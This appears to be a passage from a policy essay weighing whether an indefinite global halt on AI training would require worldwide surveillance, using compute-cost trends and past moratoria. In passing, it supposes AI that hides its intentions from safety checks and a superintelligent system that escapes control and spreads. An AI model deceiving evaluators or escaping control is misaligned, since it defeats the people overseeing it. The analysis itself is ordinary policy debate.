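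Still, governments behave as if the prize were large. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and finds little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. This is how states act without a halt. Agreeing to one would change their incentives, as Gan's model illustrates, but would not remove the temptation to cheat.

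### How cheap training could become

Matthew Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, a figure he derives from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its cap at the same figure, so if Barnett is right, the treaty would one day permit training human-level AI unless governments lowered the cap.

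The figure is roughly the amount of computation one H100 could do in 30 years at peak speed, so it seems to count only what a person learns while growing up. It leaves out the evolution that gave the brain its structure. The brain runs on 12 watts, which is good evidence that a small device can be intelligent, but it doesn't show how soon engineers could build one or how much computing they would use to develop it.

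How soon a halt would become very hard to enforce depends as much on the compute human-level AI would need today as on how low that requirement would have to fall. Suppose human-level AI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The requirement would fall to 10^24 FLOP in a little over eight years if efficiency tripled annually, but in about 23 years if it rose by half annually. "A few decades" is therefore a reasonable guess, but it could be much too long.

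Matthew Barnett also warns that better hardware would defeat a ban on chips. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would lose its effect in about seven to ten years. A commenter on his essay objected that a tenfold price rise would remove much of the reason to keep developing the technology. The objection seems right for the hardwired pause, under which factories would stop making training chips. It is less convincing for a halt that let companies keep improving chips for games or inference, because people might find ways to train AI on those chips.

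### Whether governments would have to police ideas

Supporters of a long halt mostly concede that governments would have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues' treaty explicitly restricts it. Rob Bensinger, who favoured a total stop in the 2023 debate, went further in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, arguing that even alignment research could not be permanently exempt. He wanted people to ask how much each line of alignment research would also make AI more capable.

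Many halts would not need to stop algorithmic progress entirely. A halt meant to last 15 years only has to slow progress enough to keep dangerous training out of reach for that long. Ending public funding, closing commercial laboratories and prosecuting the most serious violations might be enough, even if some researchers kept working in secret. Matthew Barnett concludes that police all over the world would have to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech, but he is considering what it would take to stop algorithmic progress altogether.

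Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort by at least 90%, but nobody has tested this, and the most valuable discoveries might come from the people who ignored the ban. The ban would also restrict the freedom of everyone in the field, even if nobody was watching them.

In the debate over an AI halt, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that California has almost stopped building houses without becoming a police state, although people a century ago would have thought that impossible. Matthew Barnett replied that zoning did bring the intrusive expansion of government powers that people in the 1920s had feared. He added that a city can tolerate a few illegal houses, but an AI ban fails if somebody can train a banned model in Switzerland.

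Whether he is right about exceptions depends on what one violator could do. If a single superintelligent system could escape control and spread, governments could not tolerate even one violation. If the danger came mainly from companies running millions of copies in a race, governments could monitor the large data centres and tolerate some small violations. Bostrom similarly distinguishes a world threatened by pollution, where a few polluters can escape punishment without causing disaster, from a world of homemade nuclear bombs, where the police have to stop nearly every bomber.

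### How a temporary halt could become permanent

A government might end up with an indefinite halt without ever intending one. Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. This is not an estimate of the probability of a police state.

He gives several reasons why governments might keep extending a pause. If they required proof that a new system was safe, companies might be unable to provide it for decades, because a deceptive AI could hide its intentions. The compute overhang would grow, making governments more afraid to restart. And some people might support the halt to protect their jobs or because they disliked change.

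Strict regulation could have the same effect without a formal ban. It is legal to build nuclear power plants in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990. Matthew Barnett attributes this partly to regulators' ability to keep adding requirements.

He divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. His examples of indefinite bans include those on nuclear tests and human cloning.

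The moratoria on biological research ended when rules replaced them. At Asilomar in 1975, scientists agreed on precautions suited to the danger of each DNA experiment, and most of the work could resume. The American government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later, once it had a new system for reviewing proposals. An AI pause could end the same way if governments agreed on what a safe system had to demonstrate. But biologists already knew how to build a secure laboratory, while AI researchers have no comparable method for containing a superintelligence.

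Nuclear testing is a poor example of a temporary halt becoming permanent, because the 1958 moratorium collapsed and the 1963 treaty was a new, narrower agreement.

Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos have lasted partly because few people want to do either. Violations still happen. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison the following year. Punishing him afterwards was enough to preserve the norm, but an AI halt would have to prevent violations beforehand if the first one could cause a catastrophe.

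Matthew Barnett's best example of a temporary measure becoming permanent is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months and suspended its plan to extend reactor lives. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

However, Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had weakened it only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium restored a policy that many Germans had wanted for years. Something similar could happen with AI if a pause gave an existing opposition movement the chance to make it permanent. But no rival gained a decisive advantage when Germany closed its plants, and nobody could have run a reactor in secret.

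These examples show that some moratoria outlast their original purpose, but a few chosen cases can't show how often this happens. They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The bans on cloning and gene editing lasted because the temptation to break them was weak, whereas the 1958 moratorium, which required rivals to give up a military advantage, broke down within three years. If the temptation to build AI is as strong as Matthew Barnett says, governments seem more likely to end a halt too early than to extend it forever. OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026 is a small example of how quickly competitors return to work.

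Manheim partly changed his mind. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not convinced that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant.

Drafters can make an accidental extension less likely by setting a fixed term, so that the halt ends unless governments vote to renew it. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, the restrictions continue until the United States and China both agree to relax them. A government worried about permanence should prefer the fixed term, while one worried about a premature restart has good reason to prefer the treaty's rule.

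### Whether governments would go that far

Astral Codex Ten calls it silly to worry that a halt would lead to a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign or don't comply. Many people dislike AI enough to accept a ban, but they would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay agreed that people and states would almost certainly end the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule.

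Matthew Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not unusual. About 26% of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, and modern governments have grown enormously over two centuries. This shows that a national police state is possible, but an indefinite halt would require a global one, or a group of national ones that trusted each other's enforcement.

A disaster could make people accept harsher enforcement. Bostrom expects that if homemade nuclear bombs had destroyed a few cities, voters would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Astral Codex Ten is optimistic except about a case in which AI does something like launching nuclear weapons. The risk of a police state therefore seems greatest if governments begin a halt in panic after a catastrophe, when training is already cheap.

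Waiting to build universal monitoring is also risky if it would be necessary. Bostrom notes that a reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A government that expected to need such a system might build it early and promise not to use it fully. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to start using the system fully.

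### Limits on the enforcers

Monitoring that starts with chips can avoid intruding on most people's private lives. Measuring a data centre's electricity use, for example, doesn't reveal anyone's correspondence. But whoever controls the permitted chips could abuse that power by denying computing to political opponents or favouring friendly companies. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises concerns about interventions that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few. It accepts some safety restrictions but argues that they should be tailored to specific, measurable risks.

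Bostrom suggests a design he calls structured transparency, in which several independent parties would have to agree before the monitoring system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Applied to AI, this might mean that no single government could unlock a data centre's detailed records. Bostrom thinks such a system could be both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but he doesn't claim that anyone would manage to build it.

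Scher and colleagues also expect that safeguards could prevent governments from misusing any new powers, and point out that extensive government surveillance already exists. The second point is a weak defence, since existing surveillance is one reason people distrust new powers. A treaty would be more reassuring if it banned the use of its records for ordinary policing, required a judge's approval for searches and made each power expire unless legislators renewed it. Even these limits would work only if the government could not simply ignore courts and legislatures.

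### The danger of doing without a halt

A fair comparison has to include the power AI itself could give governments and companies. Scher and colleagues warn that if a company or state built superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people would command the world's most powerful technology. They present the halt as time to build institutions that could prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

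*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a tyranny might become permanent. AI could improve surveillance and lie detection, and a country that became much stronger than all others could turn into a world government in practice. With no rivals and with AI to help preserve its constitution, that government might last for an extremely long time. Some of these tools would require more advanced AI than a halt would allow, so a tyranny created to enforce the halt might have fewer ways to entrench itself.

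Matthew Barnett agrees that AI's potential to enable totalitarianism is a decent argument for preventing it, but thinks building a totalitarian state to do so would be self-defeating. This is a good objection to universal surveillance but a much weaker one to inspecting chip factories. Both sides also have to explain how concentrated power would become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, beyond the concentration itself, this also requires showing why courts, rivals or other means of correction would fail.

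### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about predictions, and governments could learn more about them before choosing an indefinite halt.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a halt would bring enormous wealth | Countries that use the most AI grow several times faster than the rest | Growth stays modest, or governments conclude that nobody could control the AI |
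| Training will become cheap enough for almost anyone | Small groups keep matching old frontier models without copying larger ones | Progress slows sharply once large training runs stop |
| Governments would have to police research everywhere | Researchers with ordinary computers keep finding large savings | Losing legal funding and large clusters is enough to slow research |
| Governments would accept a police state | Voters support monitoring home computers after an AI disaster | Governments relax a halt when it starts to affect home computers |
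| A temporary halt would become permanent | Governments renew pauses without saying what would end them | Pauses end on schedule or when their conditions are met |

Some of this evidence would be available only after a halt began. A short pause could provide part of it by showing whether governments restart when they promised and how much progress continues without large training runs.

### Which halts escape the argument

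At the start of the debate, David Manheim wrote in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little until somebody specifies what it includes, when and how it would work, and what the concrete steps are. The argument about surveillance applies much better to some versions of a moratorium than to others.

A pause of a few months on the largest training runs would create almost no need for worldwide surveillance, provided the pause really ends, because training could not become cheap enough in that time to require searches of homes. A five-year pause with an expiry date would also avoid that need unless methods improve much faster than expected or governments keep renewing the restrictions. The hardwired pause would reduce the number of training chips over ten years, but it could still require worldwide surveillance if people learned to train dangerous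 models on ordinary computers.

A halt that lasts until a condition is met avoids the need for worldwide surveillance only if the condition is met while training is still expensive. If ten years of safety research were enough to meet it, nobody would have to enforce the halt for fifty. Matthew Barnett expects the benefits of extra time to diminish as a pause gets longer, while the drawbacks may grow.

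An open-ended halt could also avoid a police state if governments limited enforcement. They could announce from the start that they would never monitor personal computers, and that they would end or replace the halt if it came to depend on doing so. They would have to accept that the halt might fail. According to Astral Codex Ten, a total stop might still gain a few decades. In an online forecasting model that at the time predicted the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition) for 2040, the harshest computing limits tested delayed it only to 2070.

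The surveillance argument is strongest against a halt that must last indefinitely, allow no violations anywhere and continue after ordinary computers can train dangerous AI. Governments could hardly enforce such a halt without watching what people do at home.
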